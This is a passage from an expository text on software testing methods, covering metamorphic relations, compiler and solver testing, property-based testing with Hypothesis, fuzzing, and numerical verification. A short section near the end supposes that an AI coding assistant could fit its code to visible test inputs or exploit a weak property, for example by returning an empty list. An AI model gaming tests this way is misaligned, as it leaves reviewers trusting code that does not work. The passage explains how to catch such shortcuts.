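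The converse relation is much more effective. It requires the answer to rise between k² − 1 and k², because k² is a perfect square. The faulty function returns k for both inputs when k is above 2²⁶, so a random k exposes the fault 97.8% of the time, as often as comparing the function with the exact implementation at k² − 1.

Before relying on a relation, a tester should consider which likely mistakes would satisfy it. Multiplying by 4 preserves rounding errors, just as reordering the employees preserves a wrong tax rate. A relation that compares inputs on either side of a point where the right answer changes is more likely to reveal a rounding error.

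### Equivalent programs as compiler tests

Csmith's programs expose wrong code only if the tester has two compilers, or two settings of one compiler, to compare. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), instead compare a compiler's output for two versions of the same program. Two programs are equivalent modulo a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set, whatever they do on other inputs. The tool Orion produces such pairs as follows:

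1. It runs a C program on a fixed input and records which statements the computer executes.
2. It randomly deletes some of the statements that did not run.
3. It compiles the original and the shortened version with the same compiler.
4. It runs both on the same input and compares the outputs.

The deleted statements did not run in the original execution, so if the original program is deterministic and has no undefined behaviour on that input, the outputs must match. If they differ, the compiler is faulty.

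The deletions can still change which optimisations the compiler applies, because it has to produce code that works for every input, including those that would run the deleted statements. In one case, Orion started with a program from GCC's test suite that every compiler handled correctly. The program checks nine one-byte values and calls `abort` if any of them is wrong. None of the calls ran, so Orion deleted some of them. This made the function short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy it into the code that called it. One optimisation then combined three one-byte values into a single four-byte read. Another detected that this read went past the end of the data, treated it as undefined behaviour, and removed the instructions that set the values.

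The project's slides, *emi testing*, list 195 reports that Le and colleagues had filed by March 2014. Developers confirmed 147 separate bugs, 79 in GCC and 68 in LLVM, and fixed 110. Of the 147, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, 33 made it crash, and 19 were performance problems. Wrong code made up about 65% of the bugs, compared with about a third of those that Csmith found in the same two compilers. The tool also found a few faults in CompCert's front end, but none in the parts that its proof covers.

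Orion still needs a generator, since Le and colleagues used it mostly on programs generated by Csmith. It changes only code that doesn't run. Its successor Athena both inserts and deletes such code, and *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (2016) extends the method to code that does run. Work on equivalent programs continues in *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025).

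### Solvers, graphics drivers and databases

OpFuzz swaps operators, which can change whether a formula is satisfiable, so it needs a second solver to check the result. Winterer, Zhang and Su removed that need in another 2020 paper, *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*. Their tool combines two formulas that are both known to be satisfiable, or both known to be unsatisfiable, into a new formula that must be the same.

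The formulas "x > 3 and x < 5" and "y < 0" are both satisfiable. The tool joins them with "and", introduces a new variable z that stands for x + y, and replaces some occurrences of x with z − y. This gives "z − y > 3 and x < 5 and y < 0". Any values of x and y that satisfy the original formulas also satisfy the new one when z = x + y, such as x = 4, y = −1 and z = 3, so a solver that returns "unsat" is wrong. If the original formulas are both unsatisfiable, the tool joins them with "or" and adds the definition of z as a condition, which keeps the new formula unsatisfiable. In four months the tool found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, 29 of which made a solver give the wrong verdict.

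GraphicsFuzz tests the shader compilers in graphics drivers. Shaders are small programs that calculate the colour of each pixel. GraphicsFuzz changes a shader in ways that should not affect the picture, then compares the images that the two versions produce on the same device. For example, it inserts code behind a condition that is always false but depends on a value that is unavailable during compilation. Comparing images from two manufacturers' devices would cause many false alarms, because the standards allow slight differences in colour. If the two versions' images differ noticeably, the tool undoes as many changes as it can while the difference remains, which leaves a small example for the developers.

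Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues described an early version in *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers* (2017). They found more than 60 bugs across 17 combinations of graphics processor and driver, with at least one in each. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs.

SQLancer looks for wrong results in databases. Rigger and Su's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020) uses the fact that a condition in a database query can be true, false or unknown. Suppose a table lists Ana with a salary of 3,500, Ben with 2,500 and Caro with no recorded salary. SQLancer requests the whole table and then sends three queries:

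| Query | Should return |
|---|---|
| Salary is above 3,000 | Ana |
| Salary is not above 3,000 | Ben |
| Whether salary is above 3,000 is unknown | Caro |

Together, the three results must contain every row of the table exactly once. The tester doesn't need to know which rows belong in which result, so the tool can generate conditions far too complicated for a person to evaluate. But a database that wrongly put Ana in the second result and Ben in the first would still pass. Rigger and Su found 175 bugs with this method in systems including MySQL and SQLite. 77 of the bugs produced a wrong result, and the others caused crashes or unexpected error messages.

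These successes are favourable cases for the method because the inputs are written in formal languages with precise rules. Researchers could therefore find changes that are certain to preserve an input's meaning and apply them automatically to any number of inputs. The NASA project that Segura and colleagues describe had the same advantage. Its testers wrote each query to a huge database of spacecraft measurements in several equivalent ways and found several problems by comparing the results. A tester of ordinary business software, by contrast, has to work out the relations for each program separately.

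### How many relations a tester needs

Segura and colleagues reviewed 119 papers and counted about 295 real faults that metamorphic testing had found in 36 programs. If that total includes the 147 compiler bugs, which they also describe, then about half of it comes from a single project. Most of the papers that reported experiments used fewer than ten relations, and Segura and colleagues conclude that fewer than ten are usually enough. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the number of relations researchers chose to use doesn't show how many faults they missed.

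Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured this more directly. They gave university students three hours of training and then asked them to write relations for five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. Each student worked alone and had 90 minutes per program. Liu and colleagues planted small artificial faults in the programs, between 212 and 1,905 in each, and compared three ways of detecting them with about 1,000 test inputs:

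- They looked only for crashes.
- They compared each output with that of the correct program, which served as the oracle.
- They checked the students' relations.

They scored the relations by how much of the gap between the first two methods they closed:

score = (faults found with relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found with the oracle − faults found by crashes).

For example, if crashes reveal 40 faults, the oracle 100 and the relations 94, the score is 54/60, or 0.9.

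On average, three to six randomly selected relations were enough to reach 0.9, depending on the program. Of the 99 relations that the students found, 19 reached 0.9 on their own, but 14 scored below 0.1. The relations that a single student found for a program reached 0.9 in 30 of 51 cases, while every team of four to seven students scored at least 0.95. Some teams scored above 1 because their follow-up inputs revealed faults that the random inputs had missed.

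The relations also exposed three real faults in two of the programs, both taken from published code. One fault was a line in a matrix multiplication program that set the wrong array element to 1. Nine of the ten students assigned to that program wrote a relation that detected it.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that a few relations can replace an oracle in general. The programs were small and used algorithms the students already knew. Artificial faults often affect many inputs, whereas the rounding fault in the square root function affects so few that even a perfect oracle would almost certainly miss it in 1,000 random inputs. A score near 1 means the relations found about as many faults as an oracle would have with a similar number of tests, and both could have missed some.

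### Which relations work best

Liu and colleagues found that the variety of metamorphic relations mattered more than their number. They asked four people with experience of metamorphic testing to group similar relations. Relations taken from different groups revealed more faults on average than the same number chosen at random, although the difference was not statistically significant for two of the five programs when the four people's groupings were combined. For the payroll program, a second reordering test would probably add less than a test involving overtime.

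According to Segura and colleagues, one early study recommended choosing relations with the program's algorithm in mind, but a later one found that relations close to the algorithm were less effective than those based on the meaning of the task. Several studies agree that the source and follow-up inputs should make the program run as differently as possible. One of them examined 83 faulty programs and found a strong correlation between how differently the program ran on the two inputs and the number of faults detected.

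The square root function shows a limit of that advice. Its only line runs the same way for every input, so a measure based on which code runs could not distinguish the relation that misses the fault from the ones that detect it.

The survey also found that relations for one component usually reveal more faults than relations for the whole system, so a reviewer of a large AI-written program should test its parts as well as the whole. Random source inputs worked better than hand-picked ones in several studies, and one study found faults fastest by combining the two.

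A relation can also complement a direct check. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty program that solves a system of three equations correctly but fails when two of the equations are swapped. Substituting the first answer into the equations would not reveal the fault, because that answer is right. The relation supplies the reordered system as a second input, and the program fails on it.

### The need for expertise

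The main objection to metamorphic testing is that good relations are hard to find. Zheng and colleagues say the effort and knowledge required have long limited the method's use. The experiment with students is only a partial answer, because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose programs the students understood. Even so, about one in ten of the distinct relations the students proposed was invalid. The trainers, who knew the programs well, could usually spot an invalid relation in under a minute. A reviewer without such help would discover the mistake only after investigating a false alarm.

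The survey by Segura and colleagues also describes an experiment in which 38 testers wrote either metamorphic relations or assertions (conditions that a single run of the program must satisfy). The relations detected more faults than the assertions but were less efficient to use.

The effort is easier to justify when a team uses the relations repeatedly. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that one relation can check any number of automatically generated tests. He advises teams to start with five to ten relations specific to their system. Language models can help propose candidate relations, but someone who understands the task still has to decide whether each is valid.

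That decision is harder when a relation is only approximately true. Terragni's group studied language models using relations such as the expectation that rewording a question should not change the answer. The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real failures. In some of the others, the rewording had changed the question's meaning, or both answers were acceptable.

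## Stating general properties and searching for inputs that break them

Some rules apply to a single run of a program, so a tester can check them without constructing a second, related input. On any payslip, for example, the deductions and the net pay must add up to the gross pay. In property-based testing, a developer writes a rule like this as code, and a tool searches random inputs for a counterexample. The method has four parts:

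- The property is the rule, which must hold for all valid inputs.
- The generator is the code that produces random inputs and fixes how often each kind appears.
- The search runs the program on these inputs and checks the property each time, until a check fails or the tool reaches its limit.
- Shrinking automatically reduces a failing input to a smaller one that still fails.

A property can also run the program twice or run a second program, so the same tools work for metamorphic relations and differential testing.

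### From QuickCheck to Hypothesis

Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced QuickCheck, a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. A property in QuickCheck is an ordinary Haskell function, which the tool runs on 100 random inputs by default.

One example in the QuickCheck paper is a function that reverses a list. Reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. A mistaken version of this property, which didn't swap the order, failed on QuickCheck's first test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Reversing the joined list gives [1, −2, 2], but the mistaken property requires [2, 1, −2].

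The code in this example is right and the property is wrong, so the failure is a false alarm. Such false alarms are common, and Claessen and Hughes report that the errors they found were divided about evenly among programs, properties and generators. They still considered the errors in properties worth finding, because each one revealed a misunderstanding of what the code does.

Hypothesis is the most widely used tool of this kind for Python. This test applies it to the faulty square root function:

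```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=3037000499))
def test_just_below_a_square(k):
    n = k * k - 1
    assert is_integer_sqrt(n, integer_sqrt(n))
```

The `@given` line makes Hypothesis draw a whole number k. The test then calls the function on k² − 1 and checks the result with `is_integer_sqrt`.

### Kinds of property

Most properties belong to a few families. For a payroll program, they might look like this:

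| Kind | Example | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Deductions plus net pay equal gross pay | The tax rate is wrong |
| Round trip | Saving a payslip and loading it again gives the same payslip | Saving and loading both swap the day and the month |
| Agreement with a simple model | The fast program matches a slow one that recalculates the whole year | Both programs misread the same pay rule |
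| Sequence of operations | After any series of bookings and cancellations, the leave balance equals the allowance minus the days still booked | The allowance is wrong |

Claessen and Hughes wrote two programs that decide whether a set of logical statements is contradictory. The programs used different methods, and the much more straightforward one served as a model for testing the other. Comparing them on random statements took about 30 seconds and revealed three bugs, all caused by unstated assumptions about the input. For example, the more complicated program assumed that no statement was empty.

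When a program keeps state between calls, a single call may not expose a fault, so it is useful to test sequences of operations. The tool generates a random series of operations, runs each one on both the real program and a simple model, and compares the two after every step. For the leave balance, the model could be a list of current bookings. Suppose the program adds a day back whenever someone cancels a booking, even one they have already cancelled. The tool might then shrink a failing series of forty operations to three: booking a day, cancelling it, and cancelling it again.

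Comparison with another implementation seems to be the most common kind of property. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) draws on 30 interviews at the trading firm Jane Street. Developers described such comparisons in 17 interviews, round trips in 11, and properties that only rule out crashes and similar breakdowns in seven. *Property-based testing in Python* (De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) classifies 367 tests from open-source projects, 30% of which compared results with a trusted implementation.

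When no second implementation exists, the documentation is a good source of properties. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) found that 78% of the tests an AI agent wrote were based on properties stated in the documentation.

### How a weak property accepts wrong code

Suppose an AI assistant writes a sorting function, and the reviewer tests the property that the output is in ascending order. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a faulty function that passes this test for every input. It takes the first number in the list, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and puts the first number between them. It drops any other numbers equal to the first, so it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, which is still in ascending order.

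Adding the property that the output contains the same elements as the input exposes this fault, but only if the check counts repetitions. Here are four wrong outputs for the input 3, 1, 3:

| Output | In order | Same distinct values | Same length | Same elements, counting repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
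| 1, 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last output passes three plausible checks but is still wrong. For a list of whole numbers, the checks in the first and last columns are enough together, because only one list is in order and has exactly the right elements.

Checking that a sorting program's output is in order and contains the same items as its input is not enough for every sorting task. If a program sorts employees by salary, two people with equal salaries can appear in either order and the output will still pass both checks. If the specification requires the program to keep their original order, the tests need another property to check that.

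A reviewer can test a set of properties by looking for the simplest program that would satisfy them. For sorting, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies "in order", and a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies "same elements". For payroll, a program that reports zero for every amount satisfies "deductions plus net pay equal gross pay". If a program that is clearly wrong passes, the reviewer needs a stronger property.

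### The generator decides what the test can find

Even a perfect property cannot expose a fault if the generator never produces an input that triggers it. Suppose each random input has probability p of triggering a particular fault. The chance that N independent inputs all miss it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Probability p per input | 20 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
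|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.05 | 64.2% | 99.4% | Over 99.99% |

If each generated input has probability p = 0.001 of exposing the fault, a hundred inputs will probably miss it. Running a thousand inputs raises the chance of finding it to 63.2%. Changing the generator so that p rises to 0.05 raises that chance to 99.4% with the original hundred inputs.

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, according to its *Configuring test settings*, though Jing and colleagues give 200. The higher figure may come from an old release, whose documentation shows a setting of 200. The limit applies only to valid inputs, so if a test discards odd numbers, Hypothesis runs it about 200 times to get 100 even ones. If only 20 different inputs exist, it may stop after 20.

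Hypothesis's default number of inputs is a compromise between running time and the risk of missing a bug, intended for tests that developers run regularly. According to its documentation, tens of thousands of inputs are reasonable for one-off tests, and new bugs in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, appeared only after several million.

Repeated runs also help, because each one normally draws new inputs. With p = 0.001, running a 100-input test on each of 20 working days has about an 86% chance of finding the fault. Hypothesis can instead use the same inputs every time, which makes the results more predictable but loses this advantage.

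The formula is only a guide, because real tools do not draw fully independent inputs. QuickCheck, for example, starts with small inputs and gradually makes them larger.

For the square root function, the chance of finding the fault depends heavily on how the test generates inputs. A test with 100 inputs drawn uniformly below 2⁶³ finds it about once in 59,000 runs. The Hypothesis test above draws k instead, and 100 inputs expose the fault 99.4% of the time even if the tool favours small numbers so strongly that only 5% of its draws are large enough to trigger it.

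Only a list with repeated numbers exposes the fault in the sorting function. If the generator draws ten numbers uniformly from 0 to 9, 99.96% of the lists contain a repetition. If it draws them from all 64-bit integers, practically none do, and the test passes even though it checks the right properties.

### Discarded inputs and trivial tests

Many properties apply only to certain inputs. A function that inserts a number into a sorted list, for instance, isn't required to work on unsorted lists. The easiest approach is to generate random lists and discard the unsorted ones, but this skews the tests towards very short lists. A random list of five different numbers has a 1 in 120 chance of being sorted, and a list of ten has about a 1 in 3.6 million chance.

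Claessen and Hughes counted the lists in a QuickCheck test that required sorted inputs. Of the 100 lists, 49 were empty and 32 had a single element. Only one had five elements, and none had more. QuickCheck still reported that the test had passed. A generator that produces only sorted lists, for example by sorting random ones, avoids this bias toward short lists.

Claessen and Hughes had the same problem in a larger program, which takes two expressions containing variables and looks for substitutions that make them identical. Most of its properties apply only if such substitutions exist. Two random expressions rarely match unless one is just a variable, which matches almost anything, and more than 95% of the test cases that met the condition were of this trivial kind. They then produced matching pairs by replacing different parts of one random expression with variables, which cut the share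 of trivial cases to between 20% and 25%.

Nested data, such as a company's tree of departments, causes a different difficulty. Suppose a generator creates a single department with probability 1/3, and otherwise creates a branch with two subtrees, each generated in the same way. Let q be the probability that the process ever finishes. A branch finishes only if both subtrees do, so

q = 1/3 + (2/3)q².

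The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is correct for a process like this, so half of all attempts would go on forever. Making branches rarer fixes this but produces mostly tiny trees. Claessen and Hughes instead give the generator a size limit and halve it at every branch, so the process always ends but can still produce large trees.

A developer should therefore look at what the generator produces before trusting a passing test. QuickCheck can print the percentage of inputs in each category, such as empty lists. For payroll, the developer might count how many generated employees worked overtime, changed jobs during the month or took unpaid leave. If one of these groups is almost empty, the test has barely checked the rules that apply to it.

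### Shrinking a counterexample

The first version of QuickCheck reported failing inputs as it had generated them. Andy Gill, an early user, extended it to try smaller variants of a failing input, such as parts of a tree. Claessen and Hughes report that this greatly reduced the time needed to understand some bugs. Hypothesis shrinks failing inputs automatically, and a trace in its documentation shows it reducing the list [64] to [32], [16], [8], [4], [3], [2] and [1].

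The reduced input often points to the cause. De Oliveira and colleagues planted a fault in an addition function so that it subtracts y when x is greater than 10,000. They tested the property that swapping x and y does not change the result. Hypothesis reported x = 10001 and y = 1, which is at the edge of the faulty region. It could not reduce y to 0, because adding and subtracting zero give the same result. In the square root test, the smallest failing k is 67108865, or 2²⁶ + 1. A developer who recognises the power of two has good reason to suspect rounding.

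In some tools, developers have to write the shrinking code themselves, and one of the Jane Street developers warned that such code can easily produce invalid inputs. Goldstein and colleagues recommend using the generator to produce the smaller inputs, so they are always valid.

The smallest example can also mislead. If a tool reports the pair (0, 0), the developer may conclude that every pair fails, although the failure might occur only when the first number is 0. Testing a few similar inputs by hand helps avoid this mistake.

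### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A property-based test normally draws its inputs without learning much from earlier ones. Coverage-guided fuzzers, such as the widely used tool AFL, record which parts of the program each input reaches and use this information to choose the next ones:

1. The user supplies a few sample inputs, such as small image files for an image viewer.
2. The fuzzer picks one and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a section or combining it with another input.
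3. It runs the program with added instructions that record which branches of the code run.
4. If the input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it for further mutation. Otherwise it discards it.
5. If the program crashes or exceeds a time limit, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it.
6. It returns to step 2, often for hours or days.

Keeping partial successes makes this far more efficient than random guessing. Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with the four characters "PAY1" and checks them one at a time. A random sequence of four bytes matches about once in 4.3 billion tries. A fuzzer that changes one random byte per try has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next character right. Each time that happens, the program reaches new code and the fuzzer keeps the input, so the fuzzer needs about 4,100 tries on average to get all four. If the program compares all four characters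 in a single step, a partly correct input reaches no new code and this advantage disappears.

The fuzzer relies on implicit oracles, such as crashes and timeouts. A timeout is a weaker sign of a failure than a crash, since the program might only be slow. Many serious faults cause neither. For instance, a C program that reads past the end of an array may use whatever value is stored there and keep running.

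Sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler adds to a program, turn many of these hidden faults into visible failures. AddressSanitizer stops the program if a memory access falls outside the data it should use. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow in C. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, combines fuzzers with sanitizers to test open-source projects continuously.

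Even with sanitizers, a fuzzer cannot detect a wrong answer in the right format. A payroll program that deducts 2% tax instead of 20% finishes on time, makes no memory errors and prints a correctly formatted payslip. Coverage doesn't help with the square root function either, because the failing inputs run no new code.

### Running properties in a fuzzer

A developer can combine the two methods by using the fuzzer to generate inputs and the property to check the outputs. If a property raises an error when it fails, the fuzzer treats that error as a crash. A payroll program, for example, could raise an error whenever deductions plus net pay differ from gross pay.

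HypoFuzz does this for tests written with Hypothesis. It varies the choices that the Hypothesis generator makes, such as how many employees to create in a payroll file and which contract each one has. The inputs therefore still follow the generator's rules, whereas flipping random bits in the file would mostly produce files that the program rejects. HypoFuzz then builds on the inputs that reach new code.

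Jane Street's developers give their property-based tests only 50 milliseconds to 30 seconds to run, and measuring coverage uses some of that time. They run fuzzers separately for hours or days. Goldstein and colleagues name HypoFuzz and a similar tool, Crowbar, as ways to use the same properties for both short tests and long fuzzing runs.

### Evidence from everyday use

A third of the 30 participants at Jane Street said their property-based tests had found bugs that other methods had missed. Eighteen valued properties in code review. One explained that a property is usually much shorter than thousands of lines of example tests and gives more confidence that the code is correct. This benefit may be greater when an AI writes both the code and the tests, because a reviewer is more likely to read and understand one rule than hundreds of expected values.

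These opinions come mostly from experienced users with a positive view of the method, and Goldstein and colleagues found only two critics to interview. All the participants worked at one company, mostly in one programming language, and the interviewers themselves research property-based testing.

The interviews also showed that developers do little to check their own tests. Eleven participants admitted that they didn't think hard enough about whether their tests were effective. Some had stopped improving a property after it caught a couple of bugs, and others trusted the generator. One recalled a bug in published code that the tests had missed because the generator never produced the case the developer had in mind. Only seven described planting faults in the code to see whether their tests would find them, and eight looked at samples of the generated inputs.

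In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) measured how well property-based tests find faults by planting small artificial ones, called mutations. Of the mutations the tests found, 76% were found within the first 20 inputs. A fault that affects 5% of inputs has only a 64% chance of being found that soon, so most of these mutations probably affected a large share of inputs. The result suggests that even a short test is worth running, but it doesn't show that 20 inputs are enough, because the 76% excludes mutations the tests missed.

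Ravi and Coblenz also found that simple tests that look for exceptions, check the type of a result, or check whether a collection contains an item were over 19 times more effective at finding mutations than other kinds. This seems to conflict with the sorting example, in which a simple property missed an obvious fault, perhaps because these artificial faults often break a program outright, whereas a plausible misreading of a pay rule does not. Simple checks are therefore a good start, but the result is weak evidence that they would detect subtle errors.

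The largest collection of property-based tests is the Hypothesis Corpus, which Liam DeVoe released in April 2026. It contains 28,928 tests from 1,529 repositories, with records of what happened when they ran. An average test covers about 30 lines of the project's own code, although some cover whole programs, so developers mostly use the method on small components, where rules are easier to state. The collection may exaggerate this tendency because it leaves out repositories whose tests need a special setup, such as a live database (*FVSpec*, 2026).

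### Why most developers still write single examples

An example test fixes one input and its expected output, such as 16 and 4 for the square root function. This is still the usual way to test. De Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of more than 30,000 Python developers by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which only 4% mentioned Hypothesis, a property-based testing library, while 53% mentioned pytest, a general testing framework. The two figures overlap because developers can run Hypothesis tests in pytest, but they leave little doubt that property-based testing is a minority practice. A 2021 estimate based on an earlier JetBrains survey was also about 4%.

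Properties are hard to think of. In 16 of 30 interviews at Jane Street, developers said that writing properties slowed their work. One found it easy to judge a single output at a glance but difficult to turn that judgement into a rule. Properties are even harder to write for programs that change stored data or depend on outside services. Most participants therefore looked for code with an obvious property, such as a pair of functions that undo each other, instead of trying to use property-based testing everywhere.

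Writing generators is another obstacle. De Oliveira and colleagues examined 213 Stack Overflow questions about Hypothesis and found that 37% were about generating data, more than any other topic. Developers at Jane Street called writing generators tedious and preferred to have a tool derive them from the program's data types. But a derived generator can produce impossible values, such as an employee aged 400, if the data type for age allows any whole number.

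Older automatic tools offer limited help. Hypothesis includes Ghostwriter, which fills in templates for common kinds of property. De Oliveira and colleagues compared it with 203 developer-written tests of kinds it should support. It could fully generate 18% of them and part of another 30%. Language models can now propose properties and generators, but they can also invent rules the code was never meant to follow. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) instructs its AI agent not to do this.

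Examples also have the advantage of showing a reader exactly what the program does in a particular case, and several Jane Street developers found them easier to understand than properties. They can record a previously fixed bug or a case that a pay agreement works out in full. A few participants used them to cover behaviour that was hard to express as properties.

Worked examples are risky as the only check on AI-written code, because a coding assistant that can see the tests may write code that handles those inputs and fails on others. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) points out that nobody can fit a program to inputs that a property-based testing tool generates only when the test runs. The assistant could still exploit a weak property, for example by returning an empty list from a sorting function. A few worked examples would expose that shortcut, so it makes sense to use both examples and properties.

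## Testing scientific and numerical software

Many scientific programs are non-testable in Weyuker's sense because nobody knows the correct output, such as the temperature of the North Atlantic in 2080. The output is also approximate, so a tester cannot require an exact value. Wrong results, such as a simulated ocean that is 0.3 °C too warm, often look reasonable.

Such a result can be wrong for three reasons. Take a program that calculates the temperature along a heated metal rod:

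- The model of the world may be wrong. For example, the equation may ignore the heat that the rod loses to the air.
- The numerical method may be inaccurate. A computer cannot calculate the temperature at every point, so it uses a grid, and a coarse grid gives a rough answer.
- The code may not implement the method. For example, it may read the heat source from the wrong grid point.

Only measurements of a real rod can show that the model is wrong, but a tester can find an inaccurate method or a coding fault with mathematics alone. It is best to do this before comparing the results with measurements. Otherwise scientists may adjust the model until it compensates for a fault in the code.

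### Nine seismic packages that disagreed

Oil companies search for oil and gas by recording echoes from underground rock and processing the recordings with large programs. Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, compared the results of competing companies' programs. The companies had developed their programs in secret and therefore independently, but many of the processing steps followed the same published mathematics.

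Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, describes the design. Nine packages, each typically about 750,000 lines long, processed the same data. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting. The researchers compared the outputs after each of 14 published steps, using the average difference relative to the size of the signal:

| Stage | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| After reading the data | 0.001% |
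| Step 4 | About 8% |
| Steps 6 to 10 | About 30% to 100% |
| Final step, where geologists inspect the data | About 100% |

Agreement fell from six significant figures to one, but geologists relied on two or three for some of their conclusions. Hatton warns that the differences could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

The hardware and compilers do not explain the disagreement, because a single package gave results that matched to four figures on different machines. Some outputs were shifted by one or two positions, a typical sign of an array index that is off by one. The researchers corrected these shifts before measuring the disagreement, so the table does not include them. They also reported several discrepancies to the developers, who found a fault in every case and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. Different packages were furthest from the rest at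 different steps, so no single package caused the disagreement.

The developers traced only some of the discrepancies, so the causes of the remaining disagreement are less certain. Some of it may have come from reasonable choices that the specification left open. Hatton found that disagreement was two to seven times larger for another 20 steps whose details varied between companies.

In a parallel experiment, Hatton checked 123 packages from many industries, all in regular use, with a tool that looks for misuse of the programming language without running the code. The tool found about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines of Fortran and 8 per 1,000 lines of C. Many such faults never cause a failure, so these figures are a poor measure of how wrong the results were.

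Both experiments are more than 30 years old, and their figures may not apply to current software. Researchers have done little to update them. In a later paper, *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton observes that researchers have put much more work into counting defects than into measuring their effect on a program's output. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) still draws on Hatton's studies from the 1990s.

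### Manufactured solutions

The method of manufactured solutions gives a tester a problem with a known answer, even if the program solves equations that nobody can solve by hand. For the rod, let x run from 0 to 1 and let both ends stay at temperature 0. If the conductivity is 1, the steady temperature u(x) satisfies

−u″(x) = f(x),

where f is the heat source. A standard method divides the rod into steps of length h and calculates a temperature U at each grid point from

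(−U_{i−1} + 2U_i − U_{i+1}) / h² = f(x_i).

This method is second-order, which means that halving h should divide the error by about four.

Normally the user supplies f and the program finds u. The tester works the other way round:

1. Choose a solution, such as u = 1.6x²(1 − x)². It is 0 at both ends and 0.1 in the middle.
2. Put it into the equation to find the source that makes it exact. Here f = −u″ = −3.2 + 19.2x − 19.2x².
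3. Give the program this source and solve for the temperatures.
4. Subtract the chosen solution at every grid point and record the largest error.
5. Halve h and repeat at least twice.
6. Calculate the observed order, which is log₂(error at h / error at h/2).

The chosen solution does not have to be realistic. This source cools the rod near its ends, which would be strange in practice, but the program should still solve the equation correctly.

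The table shows the errors of a correct program next to those of a hypothetical faulty one that is meant to use the same method:

| Spacing h | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 0.05 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| 0.025 | 0.00025 | 0.0010 |
| Observed order | 2 | 1 |

On the coarsest grid the two programs are equally accurate, so a test on that grid alone could not distinguish them. The faulty program's answers also keep improving as the grid gets finer, so the fault shows only in how fast they improve.

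Real faults produce less regular error patterns. If the program reads the source from the next grid point to the right, the largest errors are about 0.044, 0.019 and 0.0085, and the observed order is about 1.2 and then 1.1. If it uses a conductivity that is 1% too high, the errors are 0.0030, 0.00025 and 0.00074. On the first two grids this program looks better than the correct one, because the wrong conductivity partly cancels the error of the method. The error rises on the third grid, which reveals the fault, and on finer grids it settles near 0.001 instead of shrinking.

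Testers sometimes estimate the order without a known solution, by comparing a program's answers on three grids. The correct program gives 0.1040, 0.1010 and 0.10025 for the middle of the rod. The first change is four times the second, as expected. Using the wrong conductivity divides all three answers by 1.01, so the ratio is still four and the program passes. Its answers converge at the expected rate to a wrong value, which the tester can't detect without knowing the correct one.

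The chosen solution must exercise every part of the equation. If u were a straight line, u″ would be 0 and the test would miss the wrong conductivity. The method also misses a fault that doubles every error but still lets the errors fall by a factor of four. It works best on smooth problems, because many programs deliberately use a less accurate numerical scheme near sudden jumps such as shock waves. The program must also accept an arbitrary source term, which may require a small change to the code.

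### Conservation laws, symmetries and limiting cases

A correct result must satisfy many physical relations, which a tester can use in the same way as metamorphic relations. In a steady state, the heat that leaves the rod must equal the heat that the source adds. The source in the example is symmetric about the middle of the rod, so the temperatures must be too. A constant source of 1 is a limiting case that can be solved by hand, with a temperature of exactly 1/8 in the middle.

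These checks detect different faults:

| Check | Conductivity 1% too high | Source read from the next point |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of heat | Passes | Fails |
| Symmetry | Passes | Fails |
| Constant source | Fails, with 0.1238 instead of 0.125 | Passes |

The conservation check misses the wrong conductivity because the rod becomes slightly cooler, and the smaller temperature differences exactly offset the higher conductivity. The test with a constant source misses the indexing fault because the source has the same value at every grid point.

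A conservation check is of little use if the program enforces the conservation law artificially. Some simulations rescale their totals after every step to remove small losses, so they always conserve heat or mass, even if they put it in the wrong place.

### Ensemble tests for climate models

Climate models are chaotic. If two runs differ only in the last digit of one starting temperature, their daily weather will be unrelated after a few simulated weeks. A new compiler can cause a difference this small, so a tester cannot check a new version by comparing its daily weather with the old version's, even when both are correct.

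An ensemble consistency test compares their long-term statistics instead:

1. Run the accepted version many times, with tiny random changes to the starting temperatures.
2. Record how much averages such as yearly rainfall vary between these runs.
3. Run the new version a few times.
4. Reject it if too many of its averages fall outside the spread of the accepted runs.

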